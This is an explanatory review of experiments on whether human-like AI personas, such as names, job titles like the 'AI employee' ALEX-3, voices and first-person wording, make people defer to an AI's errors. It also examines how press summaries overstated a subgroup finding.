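# Do human personas make people accept an AI agent's false claims?

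## What counts as a persona, and how deference to errors is measured

An AI persona is a human-like identity that a company gives to a software system. It can include a name, a picture, a job title, a voice, first-person speech and a friendly tone. Companies give personas to customer-service chatbots, personal assistants and AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. These systems sometimes make false statements fluently and confidently, so users have to decide when to check them. Since at least the early 1990s, researchers have studied how people respond to machines with human traits. Newer experiments have tested whether those traits make people accept more of a machine's mistakes.

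Suppose a supplier's contract allows 45 days for payment. A clerk types a question about the invoice's due date into a box labelled "Document search" and gets the reply "Payment is due within 30 days." A clerk at another firm gets the same wrong answer from the same software, but there it has the name Maya, a portrait and the title "finance colleague". Is the second clerk more likely to pay on day 30 without opening the contract? The document-checking experiment with an AI "employee" called ALEX-3 comes close to this situation.

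### What the company adds and what the user does

Maya combines several cues. The job title suggests expertise, the portrait suggests that a person is answering, and a friendly greeting would suggest goodwill. An experimenter who adds all of them at once can measure their combined effect but not the effect of each cue. Even "Document search" has some persona if it answers in conversational sentences. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) lists conversational turn-taking as a human-like cue, along with names, voices, faces, emotional language and first-person self-reference. In practice, experiments therefore compare agents that have more of these cues with agents that have fewer.

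Freire and colleagues distinguish this design work from anthropomorphism, in which the user attributes human-like properties to a system. One clerk might treat Maya as a search tool despite the portrait, while another might thank a plain search box. The distinction matters for experiments because a researcher can assign a persona at random but can only measure how much people anthropomorphise.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes trust as a psychological state, a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects good things of the other party. It defines overreliance as behaviour in which a person adopts a wrong output or delegates a task they should have kept. Deference to errors is the part of overreliance in which someone accepts or acts on a wrong output. Trust and deference do not always occur together.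 A clerk in a hurry may have little faith in Maya and still pay on day 30, because finding the contract takes ten minutes.

Verification, which means checking an output against another source or one's own work, comes between the attitude and the action. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, add that people can attempt it and fail, as when the clerk opens the contract and misreads the clause. They also distinguish verification from skepticism, the recognition that an answer may need checking. Of the 18 studies in their review table, two examined skepticism and six examined verification, while nearly all measured reliance. Researchers have therefore often used the final answer alone to infer whether people checked more or less. But a fall in accepted errors could come from checking, blanket suspicion or lucky guesses.

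### Why a test needs fixed wording and both kinds of answer

A sound test of a persona changes the identity but keeps the substance of the output the same. If Maya's reply had begun "I've looked at the contract for you", the second clerk would have had another reason to believe it besides the portrait. Warm chatbots are hard to test this way because changing their tone can also change the content.

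In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave students a hard 30-question quiz with help from a simulated chatbot that gave false answers to nine of the questions. Some students saw neutral wording, and others saw a polite version that a commercial chatbot had rewritten from the neutral text. One false answer credited Hearst Castle to an invented Italian architect. Its polite version ended by saying that the matter "warrants polite further inquiry", which a reader could take as advice to doubt the answer. Students accepted fewer false answers from the polite version, but a hint like this might explain part of the difference.

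The simplest measure of acceptance is whether the person's final answer matches the AI's, but this also counts people who would have given the same answer unaided. Ibrahim and colleagues describe two measures that ask for an answer before and after the advice. The switch fraction is the share of people who drop their first answer for the AI's. The weight of advice measures how far a numerical estimate moves toward the AI's. Someone who first estimates 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has moved half the way, a weight of 0.5. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had the AI always argue against the participant's first answer on the trial that mattered, so participants could agree with it only by changing their minds.

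A test also needs to include correct answers. Suppose researchers compare two personas with a version that has none by having people judge 100 AI answers, 50 correct and 50 false.

| Invented case | Correct answers accepted (of 50) | False answers accepted (of 50) | Right decisions (of 100) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 40 | 20 | 70 | 1.09 |
| Persona that makes people readier to accept | 45 | 29 | 66 | 1.08 |
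| Persona that makes answers harder to tell apart | 35 | 25 | 60 | 0.52 |

A right decision here means accepting a correct answer or rejecting a false one. The last column gives d′, a measure from signal detection theory of how well people tell correct answers from false ones, separate from their general readiness to accept answers. It is calculated as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of correct answers people accept, F is the share of false answers they accept, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Without a persona, H is 0.80 and F is 0.40, so d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09. A score of zero would mean that people accept correct and false answers at the same rate.

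Both personas raise the number of errors people accept. In the middle row, people are more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, but their ability to tell good answers from bad barely changes. In the bottom row, they accept 60 answers in total, the same as with no persona, but more of those are wrong because people are worse at telling good answers from bad. Counting only total acceptance would miss that harm, and testing only false answers would not distinguish the two cases.

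The difference matters in practice because most systems are right more than half the time. If acceptance rates stay the same but 95 of the 100 answers are correct, people with no persona make 79 right decisions, people with the readier-to-accept persona make about 88, and people with the confusing persona make 69. The extra readiness now improves decisions on average, even though accepted errors still rise from two to about three. Whether the improvement justifies the added errors depends on the harm an accepted error does, which might be a late fee or a wrong dose. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) illustrates the limit of a one-sided test. Its researchers chose questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, and they acknowledge that the result might differ with an AI that is usually correct.

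Pak and colleagues included both correct and false answers. Students picked the AI's false answer on 25% of all trials with neutral wording and on 20% with polite wording. Only 30% of trials had a false answer, so students accepted roughly 83% of false answers with neutral wording and 67% with polite wording. The same calculation for correct answers gives 91% and 89%. The polite group accepted noticeably fewer false answers but only slightly fewer correct ones, so at least part of the change was better discrimination between the two. Trust ratings did not differ reliably between the groups, so a trust questionnaire alone would have missed the effect.

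### Two predictions about Maya

Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford, argued in the 1990s that people apply the rules of human society to machines. *Computers Are Social Actors* (Nass, 1992) described experiments in which experienced computer users judged machines by rules such as "praise of others is more valid than praise of self". In the best-known result, from *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999), people rated a computer's performance more kindly when they gave the rating on that same computer than when they gave it on another computer or on paper. In work on teams, Nass and his colleagues reasoned that people who feel affiliated with a computer will respond to it as social psychology predicts they would to a human teammate.

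In the clerk example, the theory predicts that Maya's title and manner make her more credible, and that double-checking her may feel slightly rude. People would then accept more of her answers, whether correct or false. This is an extrapolation, since the politeness experiment measured courtesy in ratings and did not test whether anyone believed a false claim.

The evidence for the "computers are social actors" (CASA) theory has also weakened. A replication database lists one attempt to repeat the politeness result, a 2020 study by Leichtmann and Nitsch that extended the idea to robots, and the data did not support the hypotheses. Heyselaar (2023) objects to the theory in a paper titled *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. Chatbots may be different, because they use language far more fluently than the machines of the 1990s. In *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*,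 a near-replication of a 2019 experiment, a human-like conversational style still made a chatbot feel more socially present, though the effects were generally smaller than in the original.

On the opposing view, a human persona should make people less likely to accept an agent's claims. A calculator has no biases and does not get tired, and people may assume that anything that looks like a computer is objective too. Communication researchers call this mental shortcut the machine heuristic. If the clerk relies on it, the portrait and the job title would make the agent look like a fallible co-worker instead of a precise instrument.

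In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues found that participants relied on AI advisors 83% of the time and on human advisors 65% of the time. But the human advisors were other participants who made their own arguments, so the quality of the arguments differed along with the identity of the advisor. The clerk's case is also different because Maya is openly software with a human persona, and a preference for AI over human advisors doesn't show how people treat an AI presented that way.

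### How often people follow a plain chatbot into error

People already defer to chatbots that have no persona, and any effect of a persona adds to that baseline. Shaw and Nave (2026) give the most detailed measure of this baseline in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, which reports three experiments with 1,372 participants and coins the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny.

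Their participants worked through seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which have tempting wrong answers. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult ChatGPT in a window beside each puzzle, with no added name, face or job title. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short, confident explanation. Because the researchers scripted the errors, the age of the underlying model, GPT-4o, matters little.

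In the first experiment, 121 of the 359 participants had no AI, and they solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Participants with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They opened the chat on slightly more than half of the trials, and then followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and false advice 79.8% of the time. Those rates give a d′, a measure of how well people told correct advice from false, of about 0.6, so they noticed some of the errors, but not many. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

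The 79.8% figure covers only the trials on which people opened the chat. Over all trials with a faulty AI, people opened the chat and adopted its wrong answer about 42% of the time. The 79.8% also counts everyone who agreed with the chatbot, including some who would have made the mistake anyway, because its wrong answer was the one people tend to reach by themselves. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better estimate of the harm because it compares randomly assigned groups.

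Deference also depends on incentives and feedback. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. Those participants rejected false advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% of the time for the others. Feedback does not eliminate deference, however. Jones and colleagues had an AI argue for the wrong answer on four questions in a row and revealed the truth after each conversation, but the AI still persuaded 61% of participants on the fifth question.

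If people who consult a plain chatbot already follow four in five of its false answers, adding a persona can raise that rate by at most 20 percentage points, but could lower it by much more. Shaw and Nave also found that people who reported more trust in AI followed faulty advice more often. That finding compares different people, so it does not show that a portrait that raises someone's trust will also make them defer more.

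### Averages, subgroups and results of "no effect"

Experimenters usually report an average treatment effect, the mean outcome with the persona minus the mean outcome without it. Random assignment makes the comparison fair because the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. But the average can hide opposite effects on different people. If Maya raised acceptance of false answers by ten points among half of all clerks and lowered it by ten among the other half, the average effect would be zero even though every clerk was affected. The social-actors theory could then be right about some people and the machine heuristic about others.

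Researchers look for such patterns in subgroups, where it is easy to make mistakes. If a persona has no effect, testing 20 unrelated subgroups at the usual 5% threshold gives a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result. Small groups also produce erratic estimates. A subgroup effect is more credible if the researchers named the group in advance and tested whether the effect in that group differs from the effect in the others.

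Even groups defined in advance can mislead if people sort themselves into them. Shaw and Nave planned to compare "AI-Users", who opened the chat at least twice, with "Independents", who opened it once or never. In the untimed condition of their second experiment, the AI-Users solved 80.0% of the puzzles when the chatbot was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. The Independents' accuracy hardly depended on the chatbot, which is close to what one would expect from people who rarely read its answers. These results do not show that an Independent who became an AI-User would have the same swing in accuracy.

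In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues compared how often the AI persuaded people to accept true and false answers. It succeeded 76% of the time with true answers and 82% with false ones, and the difference was not significant. But with about 120 trials, a rough calculation puts the plausible range from a 20-point advantage for false answers to a 9-point advantage for true ones, so the data are consistent with either a sizeable effect or none.

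An equivalence test can support the claim that an effect is negligible. The researcher first sets the smallest effect that would matter, say five percentage points in either direction, and checks whether the data rule out effects that large. In the standard version, the 90% confidence interval must lie within those bounds. An interval from −2 to +3 points passes and one from −2 to +9 fails, although neither result would be significant in an ordinary test. Passing takes large samples. If each person judges one false answer and about half accept it, a researcher needs roughly 1,700 people per group for an 80% chance of passing with five-point bounds when the persona has no effect.

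## An AI employee called ALEX-3: the document-checking experiment

Some companies give an AI agent a job in the hierarchy as well as a name. The journalist Evan Ratliff started HurumoAI, a company in which he is the only human. His two co-founders, Kyle Law and Megan Flores, are AI agents with their own email addresses, and the company's only product is an app that promises to automate procrastination. Krass quotes him in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* as "trying to document at an extreme level what's happening". HurumoAI is partly a joke, and with only one human it can't show how managers in general treat an agent with a job title.

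Plainer personas are already common. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources (HR) and finance. Of these, 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisation chart or on a "work chart" of human and AI roles, and 31% said their leadership presents AI as an employee or teammate. The team recruited only private-sector managers, through a commercial expert network, so the percentages apply to that pool and not to companies at large. Managers who reported agents on a chart were more likely to work at firms with more than 10,000 employees (31%, against 17% of the others).

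Emma Wiles is a professor at Boston University, and her three co-authors work at the research institute of Boston Consulting Group (BCG). They use "AI employee" to mean an agent with a standing role, which can include a defined set of tasks, access to data and some authority to act. It often runs on the same technology as an ordinary AI tool. Their example is an invented agent called Heath Ledger, which matches invoices to purchase orders and drafts approval memos but cannot release a payment until a human manager signs off. That manager is in a similar position to the clerk with Maya, except that checking is now explicitly part of the job. Wiles and colleagues wanted to know whether the label "employee" makes the manager check less carefully.

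The March 2026 draft of the paper has the full tables of results. Later versions have new subtitles, and Heil describes the newest one in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a November 2026 blog post with the same main title as the paper. The sample and design are unchanged, and the main result, a fall in error detection in one subgroup, is now 17% instead of 16%.

### One set of documents and three stories about who wrote them

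The experiment ran in January 2026, a few days after the survey. (The draft gives the year as 2025, apparently by mistake, since the university's ethics exemption dates from December 2025.) Of the 1,261 managers, 857 returned. The researchers dropped 44 who failed an attention check, leaving 813.

Each manager had 20 minutes to review as many of five documents as possible, all with planted errors. HR managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budget documents, using an interface that let them highlight, flag and comment. State of Brand's *New Data Proves Your 'AI Employee' Is Destroying Trust* (2026), a trade summary, gives two examples of the errors: a cost-cutting claim that contradicted the accompanying spreadsheet, and an entry-level job that required ten years' experience.

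The documents were the same for everyone, and only the introduction differed. The group sizes here cover both fields, and the wording is from the finance version. A group of 261 managers read that they had drafted the budgets with an AI tool they had "recently started using". Another 274 read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, "your AI employee", which had joined their team six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the department's organisation chart. The remaining 278 read nearly the same story about a human employee called Alex, a recent hire from a similar job elsewhere.

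The output is identical word for word in both conditions, a requirement that many persona studies miss. But the introductions differ in more than the name. ALEX-3 has a reporting line, a place on the organization chart and six months on the team, while the tool is new. The tool's introduction also presents the manager as its user and so, in a sense, as the author of the drafts, whereas ALEX-3 wrote its drafts itself. Any of these differences could make someone check less. People tend to be cautious with a new tool, and an agent that has been on the team for six months has presumably not caused serious problems. The experiment can therefore measure the combined effect of the name and these other details, but not the effect of the name alone.

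The package also lacks most of what people usually mean by a persona. The managers never talked to ALEX-3, which had no face, voice or chatty manner, unlike the chatbot called Alex in a separate six-country trial. They only read a paragraph about it and then its drafts. Most managers took in this description. When asked afterwards who had written the documents, about 76% of the tool group answered correctly, and the figure was about 13 percentage points higher in the ALEX-3 group.

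### How the F1 score works

Wiles and colleagues score each review with a measure called F1, which combines two quantities. Recall is the share of the planted errors that a manager caught. Precision is the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors. A manager who flags every line has perfect recall and terrible precision, and one who flags a single obvious mistake has the reverse. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low unless both are reasonably high:

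F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors, and a manager flags 12 items, 7 of them correctly. Precision is 7/12, or 0.58, recall is 7/20, or 0.35, and F1 is 0.44. If only 6 of the 12 flags are correct, F1 falls to 0.375, so in this example a drop of about 0.06 corresponds to one more missed error.

False alarms can cause the same drop. A manager who still catches 7 errors but raises 17 flags instead of 12 scores 0.38. So a 16% fall in F1 is not quite the same as catching 16% fewer errors, although the two were close in this experiment.

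The actual managers flagged more selectively than the invented one. In the tool group, where the AI had no persona, about 70% of their flags were correct, but they caught only about 41% of the planted errors.

### Across all managers, the label changed very little

Wiles and colleagues found no statistically significant average effect on any of their main outcomes. Average F1 was 0.48 in the tool group and 0.003 lower with ALEX-3. The published standard error gives a 90% confidence interval for this difference of about −0.034 to +0.028. The null result is fairly informative because it would pass an equivalence test with bounds of ±0.05, which is less than one error in the 20-error example, though the researchers set no such bound in advance. Managers who thought they were reviewing the work of the human Alex had an average F1 within 0.001 of the tool group's.

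The researchers also offered managers a second reviewer. Nearly everyone in the tool group accepted when the offer was free, so a second version tied the choice to reward tickets. Managers who asked for another review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Under those terms, 46% of the tool group asked for another review, and the ALEX-3 label raised that share by 2 percentage points. The interval here is wider, from about −5 to +9 points, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

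After the review, managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, their leadership and the AI system. The tool group gave themselves 59 points and the AI 14. The ALEX-3 group gave themselves 1.5 points fewer, a difference well within chance, and the AI 3 points more, which is borderline statistically significant. Confidence in signing off did not change.

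The employee label also did not make managers more likely to want to adopt AI tools, as companies hope it will. Around 89% of managers in the tool group wanted to adopt them, and the share was no higher with the label. However, the label made people about 11 percentage points more likely to say they would be comfortable managing an AI employee.

### Managers whose firms already list agents

Wiles and colleagues then split the sample by whether managers had said in the earlier survey that their own company had AI agents on its organisation or work chart. They reasoned that "AI employee" is empty talk unless the firm lists agents this way. In the table, "chart firms" are the companies that list agents, and each effect is a difference from the AI-tool group.

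| Outcome | Effect of ALEX-3, all managers | Tool group, chart firms | Effect of ALEX-3, chart firms | Effect of human Alex, chart firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | −0.003 | 0.44 | −0.069 | +0.052 |
| Asked for extra review at a possible cost | +2 points | 50% | +22 points | −14 points |
| Accountability given to oneself | −1.5 points | 51 points | −9 points | +6 points |
| Accountability given to the AI | +3 points | 19 points | +8 points | not applicable |

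At firms with such charts, managers who believed that an AI employee had written the drafts did worse, by roughly one or one and a half errors in every 20. At firms without them, the estimated effect on F1 was slightly positive (0.015) but not distinguishable from zero.

In chart firms, recall fell by about 7 points and precision by about 8. Managers who only flagged less would tend to catch fewer errors but keep their precision, because people usually mark the clearest mistakes first. The fall in both suggests that the managers had become worse at telling errors from sound text, as with the confusing persona in the invented table of 100 answers. The evidence on precision is weaker because chart firms did not differ significantly from other firms on that measure.

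The human Alex also had a name, a reporting line and six months on the chart, but in chart firms the estimates for him are the opposite of those for ALEX-3, with more errors caught and fewer requests for help. If those estimates are right, tenure and a place on the chart cannot by themselves explain the ALEX-3 result. Krass writes that managers checked most carefully when they thought a human had done the work, but this is true only of the point estimates in chart firms. Across the whole sample, managers checked human Alex's drafts as carefully as the tool's.

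The draft's formal comparison with the human employee also adds less than it appears to. Wiles and colleagues re-ran their model with human Alex as the baseline and reported that the AI-employee effect in chart firms again stood out. But this is the same regression with a different reference group, so the key coefficients are necessarily identical in the two analyses (−0.084 for F1, with a standard error of 0.039). The model assumes that working at a chart firm makes the same difference to people reviewing the tool's drafts as to people reviewing the human's, so it cannot estimate the two comparisons separately.

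### How much weight the subgroup result can bear

The draft does not report how many managers in each group came from chart firms. If they made up 23% of the final sample, as in the survey, there were about 187 of them, or roughly 62 per group. F1 scores exist for only 713 of the 813 managers, which leaves about 55 per group for the main result.

The draft plots 90% intervals, which are narrower than the more usual 95% ones. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives these ranges for the effects of ALEX-3 in chart firms:

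- F1 fell by somewhere between 0.01 and 0.13, which is anything from a trivial decline to losing more than a quarter of the baseline score. A 95% interval would just about reach zero.
- Requests for extra review rose by between 9 and 35 points.
- The share of accountability that managers gave themselves fell by between 2 and 17 points.

The rise in review requests is the best supported of these results. The difference between chart firms and other firms has a p-value of about 0.004 for review requests and about 0.03 for F1, and for accountability it is significant only at the 10% level. The researchers registered five families of outcomes. The simplest correction for five tests lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, and only the p-value for review requests is below that.

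The modelling assumption about human Alex also affects the size of the estimates. Because the model pools the two comparison groups, the baseline for chart firms comes partly from people who reviewed the human's drafts, and those people did relatively well. Based on the published coefficients, a direct comparison between ALEX-3 and the tool would show F1 falling by closer to 0.06 than 0.07, and review requests rising by closer to 20 points than 22. These estimates would also be more uncertain.

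It also matters whether the researchers chose this subgroup before they saw the data. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the study's entry in the American Economic Association's trial registry (number 17596), set out the three framings, the outcomes and a plan for about 260 people per group before the experiment began. Its public fields include no split by organisation chart, and chart status is not among the three characteristics listed for balancing the random assignment (HR or finance, how often the person reviews others' work, and daily use of AI). The detailed analysis plan is not public. Wiles and colleagues call the split their primary test of whether the effect varies but don't say when they chose it. Heil writes that it was not the primary split they had registered.

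The subgroup result has some points in its favour. The managers answered the question about charts before they saw any framing, so the framing cannot have changed who was in the subgroup. The researchers also had a theoretical reason for the split. When they instead split the managers by daily AI use, by work in the technology industry or by work at a firm with more than 1,000 employees, the pattern did not appear. This makes it less likely that chart status merely stands in for company size or enthusiasm about AI.

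Chart status is still a single self-reported answer, and the managers who said yes gave other answers that look a little odd. They were more likely to say that their organisation frames AI as a tool (76% against 56%), as a teammate (51% against 24%) and as a way to accelerate careers (51% against 27%), but also twice as likely to say that it dissuades people from using AI (18% against 9%). Large firms may well send mixed messages. But some respondents may tick "yes" readily, and these people could also respond differently to a paragraph about an AI employee.

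The result is best treated as a promising lead for a new study that deliberately recruits managers from chart firms. That study would need far more than 55 of them per group, because just halving the width of the intervals would take about four times as many.

### What happened to the average in the retelling

Most readers know this experiment from summaries, many of which omit that it found no effect on average and an effect only in a subgroup. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarises a *Harvard Business Review* article by members of the team, reports that managers in a study of more than 1,200 identified 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee. BCG's *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) repeats the 18% figure in connection with a *Wall Street Journal* piece. Both give the impression that the figure applies to all 1,200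 managers, but the analysis included only 813, and the effect appeared in perhaps a quarter of those.

O’Donnell (2026) reported in the *MIT Technology Review* article *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* that people caught 18% fewer errors and that a name matters "a lot". The 18% figure conflicts with the study's data if it is taken as a claim about the average manager. An 18% fall from the average recall of 41% would be about 7 percentage points, but the full-sample interval for the change in recall runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of 3.

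Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ‘employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, a *Fortune* article, also reports that participants assigned to the AI employee found fewer errors, but does not mention the average. It adds that they were more worried about being replaced and trusted their company's use of AI less. In the March draft, those associations come from the survey, where managers whose leaders talk about AI as a teammate report more worry and less trust. These managers differ from others in many ways. When the researchers randomly assigned the label, concern about job security did not change.

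The omission began close to the source, when Kropp, Bedard and colleagues wrote on the BCG institute's website that humanising AI can shift accountability and reduce the quality of review, but did not mention that the average effects were null. MIT IDE's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026), which presents the same work to an academic audience, reports effects among managers at chart firms and little evidence of any elsewhere. Krass and Human Resources Director's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* also report that most managers barely reacted.

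### Whose mistake is it?

Wiles and colleagues explain the subgroup result through accountability. Earlier research on judgment found that people scrutinise information harder when they expect to answer for their decision. A manager who drafts a budget with a tool owns its mistakes because the work is hers. When an employee drafts it, she is supervising, and blame for a mistake falls more naturally on the employee. Wiles told *Human Resources Director* that an error in a spreadsheet feels like your own, but that if you start calling the spreadsheet Steve, you might come to believe that Steve made it. Krass reports that one manager the team interviewed described an agent called Kevin, whose errors prompted the question "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

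Shifting blame to a human employee has some practical meaning, since a company can retrain, discipline or dismiss the person. It can't meaningfully do any of that to Kevin. Wiles and colleagues call the resulting gap an "accountability wedge", where managers feel that the AI is partly responsible but humans still bear all the real consequences.

The results in chart firms fit this account, since managers there checked less well and also shifted accountability from themselves to the AI. Their sign-off confidence did not rise either, which counts against the simpler explanation that they checked less because they thought ALEX-3 was good at its job. Wiles described their attitude as "it's already not my job". But managers assigned accountability only after finishing the review, so some may have checked poorly first and then shifted the blame because they suspected they had done a bad job.

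The requests for extra review can also be explained in more than one way. According to Heil, the newest version of the paper calls the pattern a "hot potato" effect, in which managers pass the work on before anyone can blame them for it. However, under the ticket rule, asking for help was the winning choice for anyone who had caught fewer than half the errors, as the average manager had. The March draft compares each manager's decision about asking for help with his or her performance. In chart firms, the ALEX-3 label raised the share of decisions that matched performance by about 17 percentage points. Many of the extra requests therefore came from people who did need a second reviewer, whether or not they were also dodging responsibility.

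A second reviewer might make up for the extra errors that managers in the ALEX-3 group missed. Suppose that this reviewer catches 40% of the errors still in the documents. In chart firms, managers in the tool group missed about 63% of errors and asked for help half the time, which would leave about 50% of the errors in place. Managers in the ALEX-3 group missed about 70% and asked for help 72% of the time, which would also leave about 50% but take more of a colleague's time. The 40% figure is generous, because errors that one person has missed are probably harder for the next to find. Wiles and colleagues did not observe any second review, so the number of errors that would have remained after one is unknown.

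Wiles and colleagues recommend that companies pair each agent with "an explicitly accountable human owner", set minimum standards of review for high-stakes decisions, and make sure extra review adds to careful checking rather than replacing it. They do not ask companies to stop naming agents, and co-author Matthew Kropp told Rogelberg that firms may name them and put them on the organisation chart, provided they know how this changes people's behaviour and manage for it.

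The advice is easy to follow and follows from the accountability explanation, but the experiment did not test it. No group read that a particular person would be responsible for ALEX-3's mistakes. A follow-up could keep the agent's title and place on the chart, and tell half the managers that any error left in the budget will count against them personally. If the accountability explanation is right, those managers should catch as many errors as managers checking a tool.

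## Chatbots that say "I" and speak aloud

ALEX-3 had a job title and a place on the organisation chart, but the managers never talked to it. People usually meet an AI persona in conversation, where the software calls itself "I" and may answer aloud. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn et al., 2024) tested both cues in one experiment. Designers had already disagreed about the pronoun. Apple's guidelines for its voice assistant Siri told developers to avoid personal pronouns, while ChatGPT used "I" freely.

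### A voice did more than a pronoun

The 2,165 participants, US adults aged 18 to 90, each asked a simulated chatbot 20 prepared questions about health, medications, careers, travel and cooking, and received prewritten answers. Half the participants only read the answers, and the other half also heard a computer-generated female voice read them aloud. Each answer opened with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found", and the rest of the text was identical for everyone.

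After each answer, participants rated how accurate it was and how risky it would be to rely on it if it were wrong, and said whether they would check it against other sources. At the end, they rated how human-like and trustworthy the system was.

| Rating | Effect of adding a voice | Effect of "I" instead of "the system" |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness of the system | Higher | None detected |
| Accuracy of the answers | Higher, with a smaller rise for medications and careers | None overall; higher for medications, lower for careers |
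| Risk of relying on a wrong answer | None detected | None overall; lower for medications, higher for careers |
| Intention to check other sources | None overall | None overall |
| Trustworthiness of the system | None detected | None detected |

The voice made the system seem more human and its answers seem more accurate, but it did not change whether people said they would check them. The pronoun "I" did not make the system seem more human. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" made detailed drug information sound like it came from an expert, but made answers about careers sound like mere opinion. They also point out that people may have stopped reading the opening because it was the same 20 times in a row. Chatbots that use "I" throughout a conversation could have a larger effect.

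Even the voice effect was small. On the usual reading of the published coefficients, voice raised a typical participant's chance of calling an answer "completely accurate" from about 33% to 38%. Using "I" raised that chance by about two percentage points for medications and lowered it by about two for careers.

The accuracy results are also less certain than they look. The paper reports a standard error of 0.004 for the voice effect, compared with 0.03 and 0.04 in its models of risk and checking, although the same people gave all three ratings. Participants differed so much in how generously they rated accuracy that a standard error of about 0.035 is more plausible. The voice effect would then still be significant, at nearly three standard errors from zero. The "I" effects would be much closer to the threshold for significance, and the one for careers would be borderline.

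People who saw the system as more human-like also rated it as more trustworthy, but this is a comparison between different people. Some of the correlation comes from how human-likeness was measured, because one of the five items on that scale asked how competent the system seemed.

A larger limitation for measuring deference is that the experiment did not compare true answers with false ones or require anyone to act on an answer. If a voice makes people rate every answer as slightly more accurate, they may well accept more errors, but these ratings can't show whether they do.

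### Errors that people hear and errors that people read

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,222 participants in total. Participants judged the credibility of short general-knowledge texts, half of them accurate and half containing deliberately planted factual mistakes or contradictions. They either heard the texts from a voice assistant, read them as a chatbot's answers that appeared on screen as if someone were typing, or read them on a static encyclopedia page.

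In both experiments, people were worse at telling accurate texts from flawed ones when they heard them than when they read them on an encyclopedia page. Errors were also harder to spot in the typed chatbot answer than on the encyclopedia page, but this difference was significant only in the second experiment. Labeling the sources Alexa, ChatGPT and Wikipedia made no difference compared with leaving them unbranded.

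Utz's *Hearing or Reading* describes a related experiment with a passage that listed the most common symptoms of appendicitis and then stated that about 80% of patients do not have them. People noticed such contradictions less often when they heard them than when they read them. The human-like voice is only one possible reason. Utz suggests that a voice makes the exchange feel like a conversation, in which people assume that the other party is truthful, but also points out that listeners cannot reread a sentence.

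The second explanation, that speech is hard to reread, doesn't depend on personas because it applies equally to a flat robotic voice. It also can't explain the result of Cohn and colleagues' experiment, where the text stayed on screen while the voice read it. Together, the experiments suggest that a voice adds some credibility and that removing the text makes errors harder to catch. An assistant that displays its answer while speaking should avoid the problem of missing text.

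Newer work suggests that part of the effect comes from the conversational format. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 people in Poland four health texts, two of them false. One false text promoted urine therapy, and the other claimed that 80% of patients with high blood pressure need no medication. People rated the false texts as more credible in a ChatGPT conversation than in an online article, but also as more credible in a discussion-forum post, which has a human author and no AI persona. With only two false texts, the result could depend on the particular claims.

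These studies support the finding about voice and extend it from general ratings to missed errors. The finding about "I" has less support, because no experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared "I" with "the system" again.

### A medical search tool that expresses doubt

A chatbot can also use "I" to express uncertainty about its answer, as in "I'm not sure, but it seems like the answer is yes." *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested such phrases in a preregistered experiment with 404 US participants. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers attributed to "AI system A", which the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. The researchers chose the questions so that exactly half of the AI's answers were wrong.

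One group saw plain answers that began with "Yes" or "No". A second group saw answers of which half began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For a third group, half began with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The last group had no AI.

| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer was correct | Reported searching the internet |
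|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 92.9% |
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 19.1% |
| First-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.0% |
| Impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 23.2% |

First-person doubt ("I'm not sure") significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy, compared with plain answers. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear") changed both in the same direction, but not significantly. A direct comparison of the two kinds of doubt found a significant difference only in willingness to use the system, which was lower with first-person doubt, so these results don't show that first-person wording works better. The accuracy of the group without AI is high partly because the AI was wrong so often.

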